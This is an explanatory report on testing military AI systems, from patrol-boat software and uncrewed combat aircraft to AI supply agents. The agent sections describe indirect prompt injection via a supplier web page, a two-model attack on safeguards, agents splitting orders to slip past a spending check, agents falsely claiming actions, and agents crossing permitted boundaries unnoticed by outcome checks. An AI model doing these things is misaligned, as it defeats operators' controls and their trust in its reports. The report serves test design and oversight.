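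The comparison with people can also mislead. An examiner can assume that a driver who passes on American roads will manage in Britain after some practice. But the department warns that an autonomous vehicle built for well-marked American roads may fail on British ones, where traffic keeps to the left. An update that prepares the boat for harbour work may also make it worse in open water, whereas a person keeps old skills while learning new ones. Each certificate should therefore name a software version, and the navy should repeat the tests for the earlier steps whenever it installs a new version.

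### Approving changes in advance

If every update needs a new approval, engineers may leave known faults in place to avoid the delay. US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve planned changes to a medical device together with the device itself since 2022. The agency's guidance for software that uses AI, which it finalised in December 2024, asks the manufacturer for a predetermined change control plan with three parts:

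- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass criteria, and the release of the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

A manufacturer that follows the plan can release those changes without a new submission. The device must keep its intended use, and a significant change outside the plan needs a new review.

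The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to military systems, has a similar but much shorter rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not trigger another assessment. The US military's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires regression tests after later changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. According to the Department of Defense, it also requires a demonstration before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

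The navy could borrow the FDA's approach for the patrol boat's camera software. Its plan might allow monthly retraining on new images, provided that each version still detects at least 95% of wooden hulls in a reserved set of test images. The plan would not cover adding night patrols. The main benefit is that the contractor must commit to a pass mark before anyone knows the results.

A plan of this kind needs to guard against chance passes and gradual decline. If each unacceptable version has a 5% chance of passing the test and the contractor submits 14 of them, there is a 51% chance that at least one will pass. The navy should therefore limit the number of attempts and replace the test images regularly. It should also compare every version with the one it originally approved, because if the plan let each update score up to one percentage point below the previous version, ten updates could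 lower the detection rate by ten points without breaking the rule.

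## Who decides that a system has been tested enough

The navy's plan for updating the patrol boat's camera software has a pass mark of 95%, but the navy could have chosen 90% or 99%. Test results can't settle which mark to choose, or whether to send out a boat that narrowly misses it when the navy is short of boats. People have to make those decisions, and US defence rules divide them among several offices.

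### Testing, evaluation and the decision to field

Testing produces data, and evaluation compares the data with a criterion. In the navy's sea trials, for example, the boat passed too close to another vessel in four of 50 encounters. Evaluators would report a best estimate of 8% for the failure rate, with a plausible range of about 2% to 19%. If the navy requires a rate of at most 5%, this result doesn't establish whether the boat meets the requirement, because the range includes rates above and below 5%. Whoever decides whether to field the boat then weighs that finding against need, cost and schedule.

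Suppose the evaluators estimate a 10% chance that the boat has a fault that would cause $50 million of damage in service. The expected cost of fielding it now is $5 million. Three more months of trials would reveal the fault in time to fix it. If three months without the boat would cost the navy $2 million, it should keep testing. If a harbour is under attack and the delay would cost $20 million, it should field the boat now, even though the evidence is the same.

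An official who wants the boat this month can argue openly that the need justifies a 10% risk. If the same official did the evaluation, they would be tempted to report the risk as 2%, and then nobody would know later that the navy had accepted 10%.

### Distance from the developer, access to its files

The company that builds the boat loses money if it fails, and the armed service that ordered it may have promised it to commanders by a certain date. The Pentagon has an independent office for testing, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), it grew out of concerns that the armed services were not testing weapons adequately and that Congress was not getting the information it needed to oversee them.

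With learned software, testers also need data of their own. Department of Defense Manual 5000.101 describes four sets. Developers fit the model to training data, tune it on validation data, and check it on test data that they share with the testers. The fourth set has no examples in common with the others, and the developers never see it. It has to represent real operations, include conditions that the training data lacked, and allow for faulty inputs.

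Suppose the contractor tries 20 versions of the camera software on 1,000 shared images, and every version's true detection rate for wooden hulls is 90%. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about one percentage point. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will be nearly 92% on average. On images the testers held back, the winning version would score about 90%.

Testers still need a great deal from the developer. The manual directs them to seek contracts that give access to the developer's computing environment, training data, trained parameters and training settings. Testers who receive only a finished boat can count its late turns, but they can't check whether their test images were also in the training data. The manual makes the programme manager responsible for much of this access, which is awkward because the manager is also under pressure to deliver on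 time.

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that raise new testing concerns. Otherwise testers may receive a "hidden AI" system and test it as ordinary software.

### What the rules demand before fielding

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is DoD Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development starts, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before fielding. The Deputy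 Secretary of Defense can waive these approvals when the military need is urgent, but cannot waive the separate legal review.

One exemption covers weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected. If the navy armed its patrol boat but the operator ashore chose every target, the boat would probably not need the senior review, even though it steered itself through a crowded harbour.

The manual also requires test plans to state how often developers retrain the models and what regression tests follow. Programme managers must set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding, and testers must support ways to return to an earlier version if performance becomes a problem. Each programme sets its own pass marks. Because the manual excludes reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training used for some of the X-62A's agents, its procedures may not cover a future combat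 aircraft trained in the same way.

In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed an invented AI programme and an invented conventional one through the planning phase of the department's main route for buying software. They found that guidance on when to retrain a model and how to manage drift was weak or missing. Their list of governing documents leaves out Manual 5000.101, which requires programmes to set triggers for new tests, so the gap may be smaller than they suggest. However, the manual does not specify what the triggers should be.

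In January 2026, the Department of War issued an AI strategy that prioritises speed. It sets a target of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and it created a board that can waive requirements not set by law. The target applies to software such as language models, not to boats, but if it applied to the patrol boat, testers who managed ten encounters a day would have time for 300. If none ended in a collision, the tests would show only that the collision rate was below 1%, while the navy's limit is 0.1%.

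No board inside the department can waive the initial operational test, because statute requires it. The senior review of autonomous weapons is the department's own policy, so it lacks that protection.

The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers AI across defence, not just weapons. It relies heavily on named individuals, and requires the main defence organisations to appoint a senior officer responsible for the safe and ethical use of AI. The British approach applies to many more systems than the US directive, under which a few top officials review a narrow class of weapons, but it depends more on each organisation's willingness to stop its own projects.

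### How an uncrewed fighter reached production

The US Air Force had to make a production decision in 2026 on its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The two prototypes are General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026) distinguishes two layers of software in each aircraft. Flight autonomy handles basic operations such as taking off, following a path and landing. Mission autonomy turns simple directions from a human pilot into complex actions.

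The programme divides testing among three groups, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing*. The companies run developmental tests, a separate team at Edwards Air Force Base independently evaluates the aircraft, and an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base assesses how it would work in service.

| Milestone | YFQ-42A | YFQ-44A |
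|---|---|---|
| First flight | August 2025 | October 2025 |
| First flight with mission autonomy | February 2026 | February 2026 |
| First carried an inert missile | 2026, by November | By February 2026 |
| **Production contract** | **17 June 2026** | **17 June 2026** |
| First fired a missile | November 2026 | July 2026 |
| Left for first large exercise | December 2026 | December 2026 |

Anduril emphasised that the YFQ-44A flew semi-autonomously on its first flight (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). The first mission autonomy tests were modest. Software from Collins Aerospace controlled the YFQ-42A for more than four hours, carrying out commands from an operator on the ground. Shield AI's software first flew the YFQ-44A on 24 February, in a flight that included mid-air changes to the mission (FlightGlobal, 2026). A Collins manager said at the time that the company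 was focusing on "aviating and navigating" and would soon move on to tactics.

On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A crashed and was destroyed after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) confirmed the accident the same day and reported no injuries. The company and the Air Force investigated together and traced the crash to the autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Defense One (2026) reported that engineers corrected the software, technical authorities endorsed the change, and test flights resumed about six weeks after the crash.

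The fault was in the flight autonomy, so the crash reveals little about the mission software. It does show that a long record is weak evidence once the system changes. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president, David Alexander, said its standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours. The YFQ-42A needed a new autopilot that could handle hard manoeuvres, and the new one had made only about 43 flights. Even 43 flights without a crash would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the chance of a crash was below about 7% per flight.

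The Air Force awarded production contracts for both aircraft on 17 June, four weeks after the YFQ-42A returned to flight and four months ahead of schedule. The Air Force wants at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, the official responsible for buying them, said the choice was based on schedule, cost and performance, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). He also said the crash had not influenced the choice.

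By that date, both aircraft had flown with mission autonomy and the YFQ-44A had carried an inert missile, but neither aircraft had fired a missile. Ordinary airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit had flown the YFQ-44A on several sorties. Even by July, no outside observer had seen the YFQ-42A carry any munition, according to TWZ's *YFQ-44A Fury Fighter Drone Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2026). The mission software was further behind. Three companies are still competing to supply it, and the Air Force plans to choose one by summer 2027.

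Important tests followed. In July, the YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target while a human controlled the weapon's release, according to Air Force Materiel Command. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported in October that an F-22 pilot had directed a YFQ-44A in flight. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes the first formation flight under Shield AI's software, which also carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range. The YFQ-42A fired its first missile, from an internal weapons bay, in a test announced on 30 November, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026).

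The June contracts covered production and further engineering but did not put the aircraft into service, and the order for the first batch had to wait for the 2027 budget. The Air Force committed to two airframes while it was still testing them and choosing their mission software. If the November shot had damaged the weapons bay, General Atomics would have had to change a design it was already manufacturing.

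### The case for moving quickly

In Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight*, Helfrich defends the programme's pace by saying that the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". The autopilot fault destroyed one aircraft over an empty desert in April, but in wartime it could have destroyed many more and perhaps led to the loss of a battle.

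This is a good argument for flying prototypes early and often, but a much weaker one for ordering production early, because engineers would have learned just as much from the crash if the contracts had come a year later. The case for ordering early depends on whether the Air Force needs the aircraft soon enough to justify the risk of modifying some of them after they are built. Flight tests cannot show whether it does, because that is a judgement about the threat.

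Failures also do less harm when the aircraft is uncrewed. There is no pilot to lose, and the Air Force says each aircraft costs less than a third as much as an F-35, or less than about $30 million. CNAS recommends that test safety policies take account of this, because many of them were written for crewed aircraft. This is sensible for solo flights over empty land, but less so once the aircraft carry live missiles and fly close to crewed fighters.

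Low cost also gives less protection when every aircraft runs the same software. Suppose ten aircraft fly each mission. If each has an independent 1% chance of being lost, the Air Force loses one aircraft every ten missions on average and will practically never lose all ten at once. If instead a shared fault destroys all ten in 1% of missions, the average loss is the same, but a crewed fighter relying on them could be left with none.

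Some lessons do require real units. Two aircraft of each type left Nevada in early December for a large exercise in Florida (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit expects pilots to learn whether they trust the aircraft and whether the radios and buttons work. A contractor's test team would struggle to find out whether pilots trust the aircraft, because its members already know how the aircraft behaves.

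### A smaller office for second opinions

The case for caution depends partly on having someone outside the programme who can say that a weapon does not work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon office that does this. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), says an internal review found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The office went from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (Military Times, 2025).

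GAO later found that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee operational and live-fire testing of 173 weapon systems. The office lost many of the action officers who assess individual programmes. The planned cut raises the average load from just under two systems per staff member to nearly four, even counting staff who do only administrative work.

Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year from the cuts. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross called them dangerous and said they put the oversight of about $74.5 billion at risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). The $300 million is a yearly saving, while the $74.5 billion is money that the office helps to oversee, most of which would presumably be well spent without that oversight. Better oversight would pay for itself if it prevented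 waste of 0.4% of the $74.5 billion each year.

Former officials disagreed about the likely effects. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, some said that weapons might reach units faster, but at the risk of losing critical independent oversight. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. That is plausible, because the armed services still run the tests themselves. A service is likely to ground an aircraft that crashes, but it has less reason to publicise that a safe aircraft loses most of its simulated battles.

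The April crash happened during developmental testing, whereas the office oversees operational and live-fire tests, so the cuts do not explain it. Any effect on the new aircraft is more likely to appear after 2027, when the Air Force has chosen the mission software and someone has to judge whether the complete system works in combat.

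## Which assumptions of defence testing fail for AI agents

Suppose the navy also wants an AI agent to keep its patrol boats supplied with spare parts. The agent reads maintenance reports, searches stock databases, emails suppliers and places orders, and it keeps notes from one day to the next. Testers give it 299 realistic supply jobs, and it handles all of them acceptably. By the zero-failure calculation, its failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. To apply that result to the agent in service, the navy needs an argument with three premises:

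1. The agent behaved acceptably in the tests.
2. The tests represent how the navy will use it.
3. The agent in service is the one that the navy tested.

If all three hold, the agent will probably behave acceptably in service. The navy relies on the same argument for its patrol boat. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) contend that agents weaken this argument. In their view, the reasoning that connects the test results to the claim about the system can fail even when the results are sound and the claim is clear.

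The study examines what testing could establish about AI agents used in command and control, the exercise of a commander's authority over assigned forces. In June 2026 the Department of War launched one such system, Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

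Richard and colleagues screened 26 public documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on. They also interviewed a dozen specialists, chosen through personal contacts. They acknowledge that classified programmes may already fill some of the gaps, and that public documents leave out much of what experienced testers do informally. They ran no experiments and inferred the weaknesses from how agents and the test methods work, so the eight assumptions are best read as hypotheses about where test results could mislead.

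### What testers need to know in advance

Defence testing assumes that a system's behaviour is bounded. Testers can't try every action, so they sort actions into classes and test a sample from each. In one of the study's scenarios, an agent proposes reassigning two military units. It would move a maintenance unit between support areas, and it would remove the unit screening the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both actions are reassignments, so a tester who samples one action from that class may examine only the harmless one.

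The Department of Defense already expects billions to trillions of possible conditions when it tests physical systems, so the number of actions open to an AI agent is not a new problem, even though an agent with 20 tools can call them in 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, different ten-step sequences. The bigger difference is that physics limits what one bad command to the patrol boat's rudder or engine can do in the next ten seconds, while nothing similar limits a command that deletes the stock database. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that self-driving cars also run in a loop of sensing and acting, but that language-model agents are general-purpose. The navy can remove much of that generality by giving the supply agent only four tools.

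*Specifiable inputs.* Testers normally choose what a system receives, but an agent chooses many of its own sources as it works. If testers run the same supply job with and without a port strike, the agent may consult different websites each time, making it hard to tell whether the strike or the websites changed its answer. The patrol boat has a milder form of this problem, because a sharp turn tilts its radar and changes what it detects next.

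An AI agent may follow instructions contained in the text it reads, a problem security researchers call indirect prompt injection. For example, a supplier's web page might contain a sentence telling any agent that reads it to buy only from that supplier. Checking the format of the data would not catch that sentence. Of the eight failures, this one is the most likely to be new, because a pattern painted on a hull can make the boat misjudge what is in front of it but can't give it a new mission.

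Defence testing assumes that a system's connections to other systems are fixed. Integration tests cover a known list of databases, tools and partner systems, but some agent software can add tools or further agents while it runs. In the study's coalition scenario, the certified list becomes out of date when an allied nation's system joins a shared network, bringing its own rules of engagement and secrecy rules.

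Armed forces have always had to work with newly arrived partners, so AI agents differ from defence systems here mostly in degree. A patrol boat gets a new radar only when someone installs one, so the navy knows when to retest. The navy could also know when to retest an AI agent if it locked the agent's list of tools and required approval for each addition, but the agent would then be less flexible.

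### Repeatable runs and stable objectives

The assumption that a system's behaviour is repeatable fails for AI agents. Two headquarters staffs could give the same planning agent the same problem and get different plans, without either staff making a mistake. Each step the agent takes becomes an input to the next, so a small early difference can change all the later steps. Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can no longer safely treat repeated trials as independent draws from a stable process.

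The steps within an agent's run depend on each other, but complete runs can still be independent if testers start each one from the same saved state and the supplier has not changed the model. Testers can then count each run as one trial and use ordinary statistics. Sea trials are harder to repeat because testers cannot reproduce the same waves. Dependence between trials is a serious problem mainly for an agent that carries its memory from one trial to the next.

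Defence testing assumes that a system's objectives are stable. The navy tells the supply agent to keep the boats at sea at the lowest cost. After several reports of engine trouble, the agent postpones an order for lifejackets and buys fuel pumps. The purchase alone doesn't show whether the agent responded sensibly to new information or misunderstood the navy's priorities.

Engineers wrote the goals of the patrol boat's planner, so testers can look up how it weighs traffic against fuel. An AI agent works out its own intermediate goals from a one-sentence instruction, and Richard and colleagues find that current practice has no general criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift. Testers can write down the right priorities for each test job beforehand, but only for situations they have thought of. Unstated intentions also caused trouble for the robot arm that had to avoid all objects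 and also grasp a tool, so the problem existed before AI agents, though agents make it much harder.

### How memory makes test results go out of date

Testers usually assume a result stays valid until someone declares a change to the system, which triggers new tests. But an agent with persistent memory can change its behaviour without any declared change. In another of the study's scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships in an area. When one watch relieves another, the agent passes on its own inferences along with actual observations without marking which are which, so the new officer can't judge how reliable the picture is. The software version hasn't changed, so no procedure requires a retest.

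The effect could be large. Suppose the testers' 299 supply jobs all began with an empty memory. In service, each job has a 1 in 500 chance of leaving a false note, such as a wrong delivery time, and a false note spoils one in five later jobs. After 250 jobs, the chance that the agent holds at least one false note is

1 − (499/500)²⁵⁰ = 39%

Its expected failure rate from this cause alone is then about 8% (0.39 × 0.2), although the navy's tests put the limit at 1%. A test that begins with an empty memory and ends after one job could not reveal this.

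The same thing happens to physical systems that learn in use, such as the Department of Defense's hypothetical vehicle that taught itself to avoid brown surfaces. But the navy could stop its boats from learning at sea and still have useful boats. Richard and colleagues point out that freezing an agent's memory may remove the ability the navy wanted, such as carrying a picture of the situation from one watch to the next. However, an agent's memory is often text, which testers can read, edit or delete much more easily than something a neural network has learned.

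Testers can find the cause of a change in an agent's behaviour by altering one note in its memory, leaving everything else alone, and comparing the result with that of a copy that has no memory. To trace a bad note to its source, they also need a record of where each note came from, which developers seldom keep. Deleting a false delivery time from the memory doesn't delete the summary that the agent wrote from it, or cancel the orders it placed because of it.

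The navy could also keep a frozen copy of the agent as certified and give a sample of real jobs to both the frozen copy and the working agent. If their answers differ, the working agent's memory is a likely cause. The frozen copy isn't necessarily right, because the working agent may have learned, for example, that a supplier has closed.

Better still, testers could run 20 copies of the agent through a whole working life of 250 jobs each, letting every copy keep its notes. On the figures above, the chance that no copy would pick up a false note is about 1 in 22,000. The testers would have to treat the results as 20 independent histories, not 5,000 independent jobs, because jobs within a history share a memory.

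### Teams of agents and the people who supervise them

*Behaviour that testers can infer from components.* The navy might divide the supply work among three agents that plan maintenance, order parts and schedule deliveries. Each agent's plan could be sound on its own but assume a different date for a boat's return to port. This conflict appears only when somebody combines the plans. The patrol boat's parts also passed their own tests, which missed the four-second delay in image processing.

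For the boat, however, engineers can specify how old an image may be when it reaches the tracker and test against that limit. The interface between agents is often a message that one agent writes and another interprets, so testers have no fixed specification to test against. Agents can also state an error more confidently as they relay it. For example, one agent writes "delivery may be Thursday", another relays it as "delivery is Thursday", and the last agent schedules a crew.

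Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker used two models together and got unsafe outputs 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The experiment shows that testing each model separately can miss a serious danger. The 43% figure does not estimate how often cooperating agents fail, because the attacker deliberately exploited the combination.

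Defence testing assumes that a human can supervise the system. If the supply agent makes 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, the supply officer has 72 seconds for each. The agent's output, not the number of staff, sets this pace. A high approval rate could mean that the agent is reliable or that the officer has stopped reading the recommendations. Operators of missile defences already have too little time to judge, so here too AI agents differ from existing defence systems in degree.

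Richard and colleagues do not assess remedies for this assumption, because that would require experiments with people, but they recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and why. The navy could also insert a few recommendations it knows are wrong and count how many the officer catches.

### Why the final result is not enough

A trajectory is the sequence of steps, tool calls and intermediate states by which an agent reaches an outcome. Suppose the supply agent gives a supplier access to the stock database, orders a pump, and then withdraws the access. The pump arrives and the database looks as it did before. A test that checks only the result would pass this run, although the supplier could have copied the navy's records while it had access.

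*NFTBench* (2026) measured how often different checks miss such violations. It covers agents that trade non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible. Its researchers altered recorded runs to create 1,357 violations:

| What the grader examined | What it found |
|---|---|
| The final state | 6 of 285 unintended transfers out of an account |
| Changes between the first and final states | 15 of 254 permissions that the agent granted and then revoked |
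| The full trajectory | All 1,357 violations |

All three graders also accepted 366 legitimate alternative runs, so the full check did not get its score by rejecting everything unusual. But a perfect score on planted violations does not show that the rules cover other violations.

Checks of outcomes also miss violations that agents commit on their own. *ScopeBench* (2026) pressured agents to reach a goal and tested whether they stayed within permitted boundaries. A mechanical check of outcomes missed 331 of 558 violations, which a language model judge found in the trajectories. Some agents crossed a boundary and still failed the task, so testers who examined only successful runs would have missed those violations.

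*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) tested three models on customer service tasks for an airline and a shop. It found that in 27–78% of reported successes, depending on the model and task, the agent had committed a violation such as breaking a policy or misinforming the customer. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested.

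Counts of violations can also exaggerate the danger. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score. But one kind of violation, present in 128 of 140 runs by the same model, was sending the user text and calling a tool in the same message, which broke the rules but didn't necessarily affect the result. Testers therefore have to grade violations by their consequences, including whether anyone can undo them.

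### What this does to the test oracle

Testers already judge the patrol boat's path by recording how closely it passes other vessels, as well as whether it completes its patrol. Instruments can measure that distance on a single scale, but the supply agent's test oracle needs rules about what the agent is permitted to do, the order of its steps, and whether its reports are true.

*DynSTEER* (2026) argues that an oracle that compares each run with a single reference answer penalises agents that find another good route, since tasks often have several valid ones. Fixed checks on recorded events avoid that problem. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) bases every verdict on the final databases, the log of calls and the agent's messages. For example, it detects when an agent claims to have taken an action but the log has no matching call. Testers can store the runs and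 grade them again offline.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses fixed checks for questions that can be answered from the records, and a language model for those that need interpretation, such as whether an email revealed too much. A single violating action is enough for the whole run to be classed as unsafe, but only if the agent carried it out.

A judge needs to see the steps an agent took. *trajectory-judge* (2026) inserted faults into correct runs. When a fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, a judge that read only the reply flagged the faulty run no more often than the clean one. A judge that checked each step flagged every such fault and none of 100 clean runs. The experiment used one testbed and two models. A smaller judge could not tell faulty runs from clean ones.

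Richard and colleagues cite less encouraging results. In the first benchmark of trajectory judges with expert annotations, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could change a verdict. Altering an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, could raise the false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend using these judges to explore and sort runs, not to certify a system.

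A judge that misses violations also weakens the statistical evidence. If it misses one violation in five at random, 299 clean verdicts support an upper limit on the violation rate of about 1.25%, instead of 1%, at 95% confidence. The verdicts support no limit on any kind of violation that the judge always misses.

### Copying, resetting and replaying agents

In some ways, agents are much easier to test than boats. The patrol boat needed about ten months to complete 2,995 encounters. If a supply job takes ten minutes, 100 copies of the agent can complete 2,995 jobs in five hours. If two suppliers claim the same payment in only one run out of 1,000, testers can also save that situation and start 300 new runs from it.

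Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When the World Is the Test Suite*, contrast software tests, which are often easy enough to run after every edit, with robot tests, which take machine time and need someone to reset the scene. But they note that version control can restore a program, not a database or an outside service. The navy can't unsend an email to a supplier either. Its testers would have to use a copy of the database and simulated suppliers, then show that these resemble the real ones, as they did with the simulated sea.

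If testers fix the starting state, the memory and every source of randomness, 300 runs will all be the same. They confirm that the result is reproducible, but they count as only one trial.

Replay saves money by returning recorded responses instead of calling live services. A recording played back in a fixed order fails when a new version of the agent makes two harmless requests in the opposite order. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore uses stand-ins that match each response to the request and to the state of the session. Even so, a recording contains no response to a request that no earlier version made. Richard and colleagues add that replay shows only that the recorded configuration is reproducible and does not test the deployed system.

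Resets can also inflate an agent's score if the agent itself is allowed to use them. Li and colleagues describe a benchmark of simulated robots in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 28% of tasks with only its sensors and 53% with unlimited resets and saved states, often by retrying a hard stage without repeating the whole task. An agent that sends real orders can't return to an earlier state and try again, so only its testers should be able to reset the test.

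*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) concludes that neither digital tests nor tests with real people and physical conditions are always better. Digital tests are repeatable and cheap, but simulated users can misrepresent how people cooperate, time their decisions and perceive risk. Details of method also matter, and UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, cites earlier joint exercises in which "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

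Testers can copy an AI agent and reset it, so they can measure very precisely how it behaves in their tests. Copying and resetting also make it practical to test agents with long memory histories. They provide much less evidence that the tests resemble real use.

### Is testing enough?

The zero-failure test requires a representative sample of jobs and an oracle that detects failures. Meeting these two requirements is the main difficulty in testing AI agents, especially when an enemy can choose some of the agent's inputs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that testing alone cannot provide the assurance that safety-critical uses demand, because nobody can list an agent's possible failures in advance. This reason is weaker than the conclusion, because the test does not require such a list.

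Analysts outside defence have drawn similar conclusions. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that most evaluation still relies on habits from testing static models, such as single aggregate scores. Brookings' *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (2026) also finds that many existing practices are poorly suited to agents that act over time.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) is more hopeful. It points out that aviation and car makers could reuse evidence across products and companies only after they had graded levels of assurance, tied to the consequences of failure. Agents are at the beginning of that process. The comparison is encouraging for agents that the navy can keep unchanged between tests, but less so for agents that rewrite their own notes every day, because an aircraft's certified software does not normally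 do that.

### Claims that testing might still support

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support broad claims about how an agent will behave. They think testers could support narrower claims if the methods mature, and many of those methods exist only in early papers. For the supply agent, four such claims might be:

| Claim | Version for the supply agent | What could still go wrong |
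|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission | It orders routine parts for 12 named boats from approved suppliers | A crisis creates jobs outside those limits |
| Correctness along the trajectory | It follows the rules on permissions and reports its actions truthfully | The rules or the judge miss a violation |
| Constraints checked before an action | Separate software blocks any order above $5,000 without approval | The agent splits a $20,000 purchase into five orders |
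| Measured run-to-run variation | It completes each test job in at least 95 of 100 runs | Its memory changes after the test |

The bounded mission is an operating envelope for the agent, an idea Richard and colleagues borrow from automated driving. Road conditions are fairly stable, but an enemy will try to push a military agent outside its declared mission.

Checking constraints is runtime assurance applied to tool calls. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the written rules may be wrong, and that a task can still be unsafe as a whole even when unsafe individual actions are blocked. The split purchase is an example. The navy could add a rule limiting total weekly spending with each supplier, but only if someone anticipates the need for it.

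Testers need to measure an agent's variation on each job separately, because an average across jobs can hide it. Suppose one agent fails one run in five on every job, while another always fails the same fifth of the jobs and always completes the rest. Both succeed 80% of the time. The navy could give the second agent's failing jobs to a person, but it could not predict which of the first agent's runs would fail.

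Some changes appear only in service, so Richard and colleagues treat fielding as a decision that the navy has to keep renewing. Evidence would expire under set conditions, and a named owner would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. The supply agent's approval, for example, might lapse after 1,000 jobs or as soon as the agent gained a new tool. Richard and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how much the agent's behaviour could change before the navy had to retest it, restore an earlier version or withdraw it.

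## What defence test methods yield when applied to AI agents

Most of the navy's methods for testing its patrol boat have a counterpart for the supply agent. Studies from 2025 and 2026 give some early results, though most of these studies come from outside defence and test commercial models on jobs such as customer service, programming and research.

### Factors for a system that reads and writes

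Wave height and visibility mean nothing to a supply agent, so testers need a new list of factors. O’Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, proposes one for defence systems built on language models:

| Category | Examples of factors | Version for the supply agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Experience, workload, deadline | A new supply officer has one hour to get a boat back to sea |
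| Prompts | Typing errors, jargon, false assumptions | The officer asks to reorder a pump that the navy never bought |
| Tasks | Complexity, number of steps | Look up one price, or plan a month of orders |
| Documents | Scan quality, outdated or conflicting content | Two manuals give different part numbers |
| System | Version of the model and the software around it | The same agent runs on a new model |
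| Answers | Number of sources needed, whether "no" or "I don't know" is correct | The stock database has no record of the part |

Some of these factors target known weaknesses. Training with human feedback encourages models to agree with the user, so O'Brien recommends including enough prompts in which the right response is to contradict the user. Models can also learn a fact in one direction only, so the agent might correctly name the pump that fits boat 7 but fail to name the boat that pump fits. Testers can probe both weaknesses with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

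The statistics of designed experiments apply unchanged to agents, and the experiments run much faster. Five factors with two levels each have 32 combinations, and running each combination 30 times takes 960 jobs. At ten minutes a job, 100 copies of the agent working in parallel would finish in under two hours. The testers could then estimate every interaction between the five factors, whereas at sea they could cover only pairs.

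The list of factors needs adapting for AI agents. O'Brien assumes a system that answers questions from a fixed collection of documents, so the list has no entries for tools that fail, notes left in memory or permission to spend money. O'Brien also reports no experiment that uses the factors, so the navy cannot tell from the article which ones matter most.

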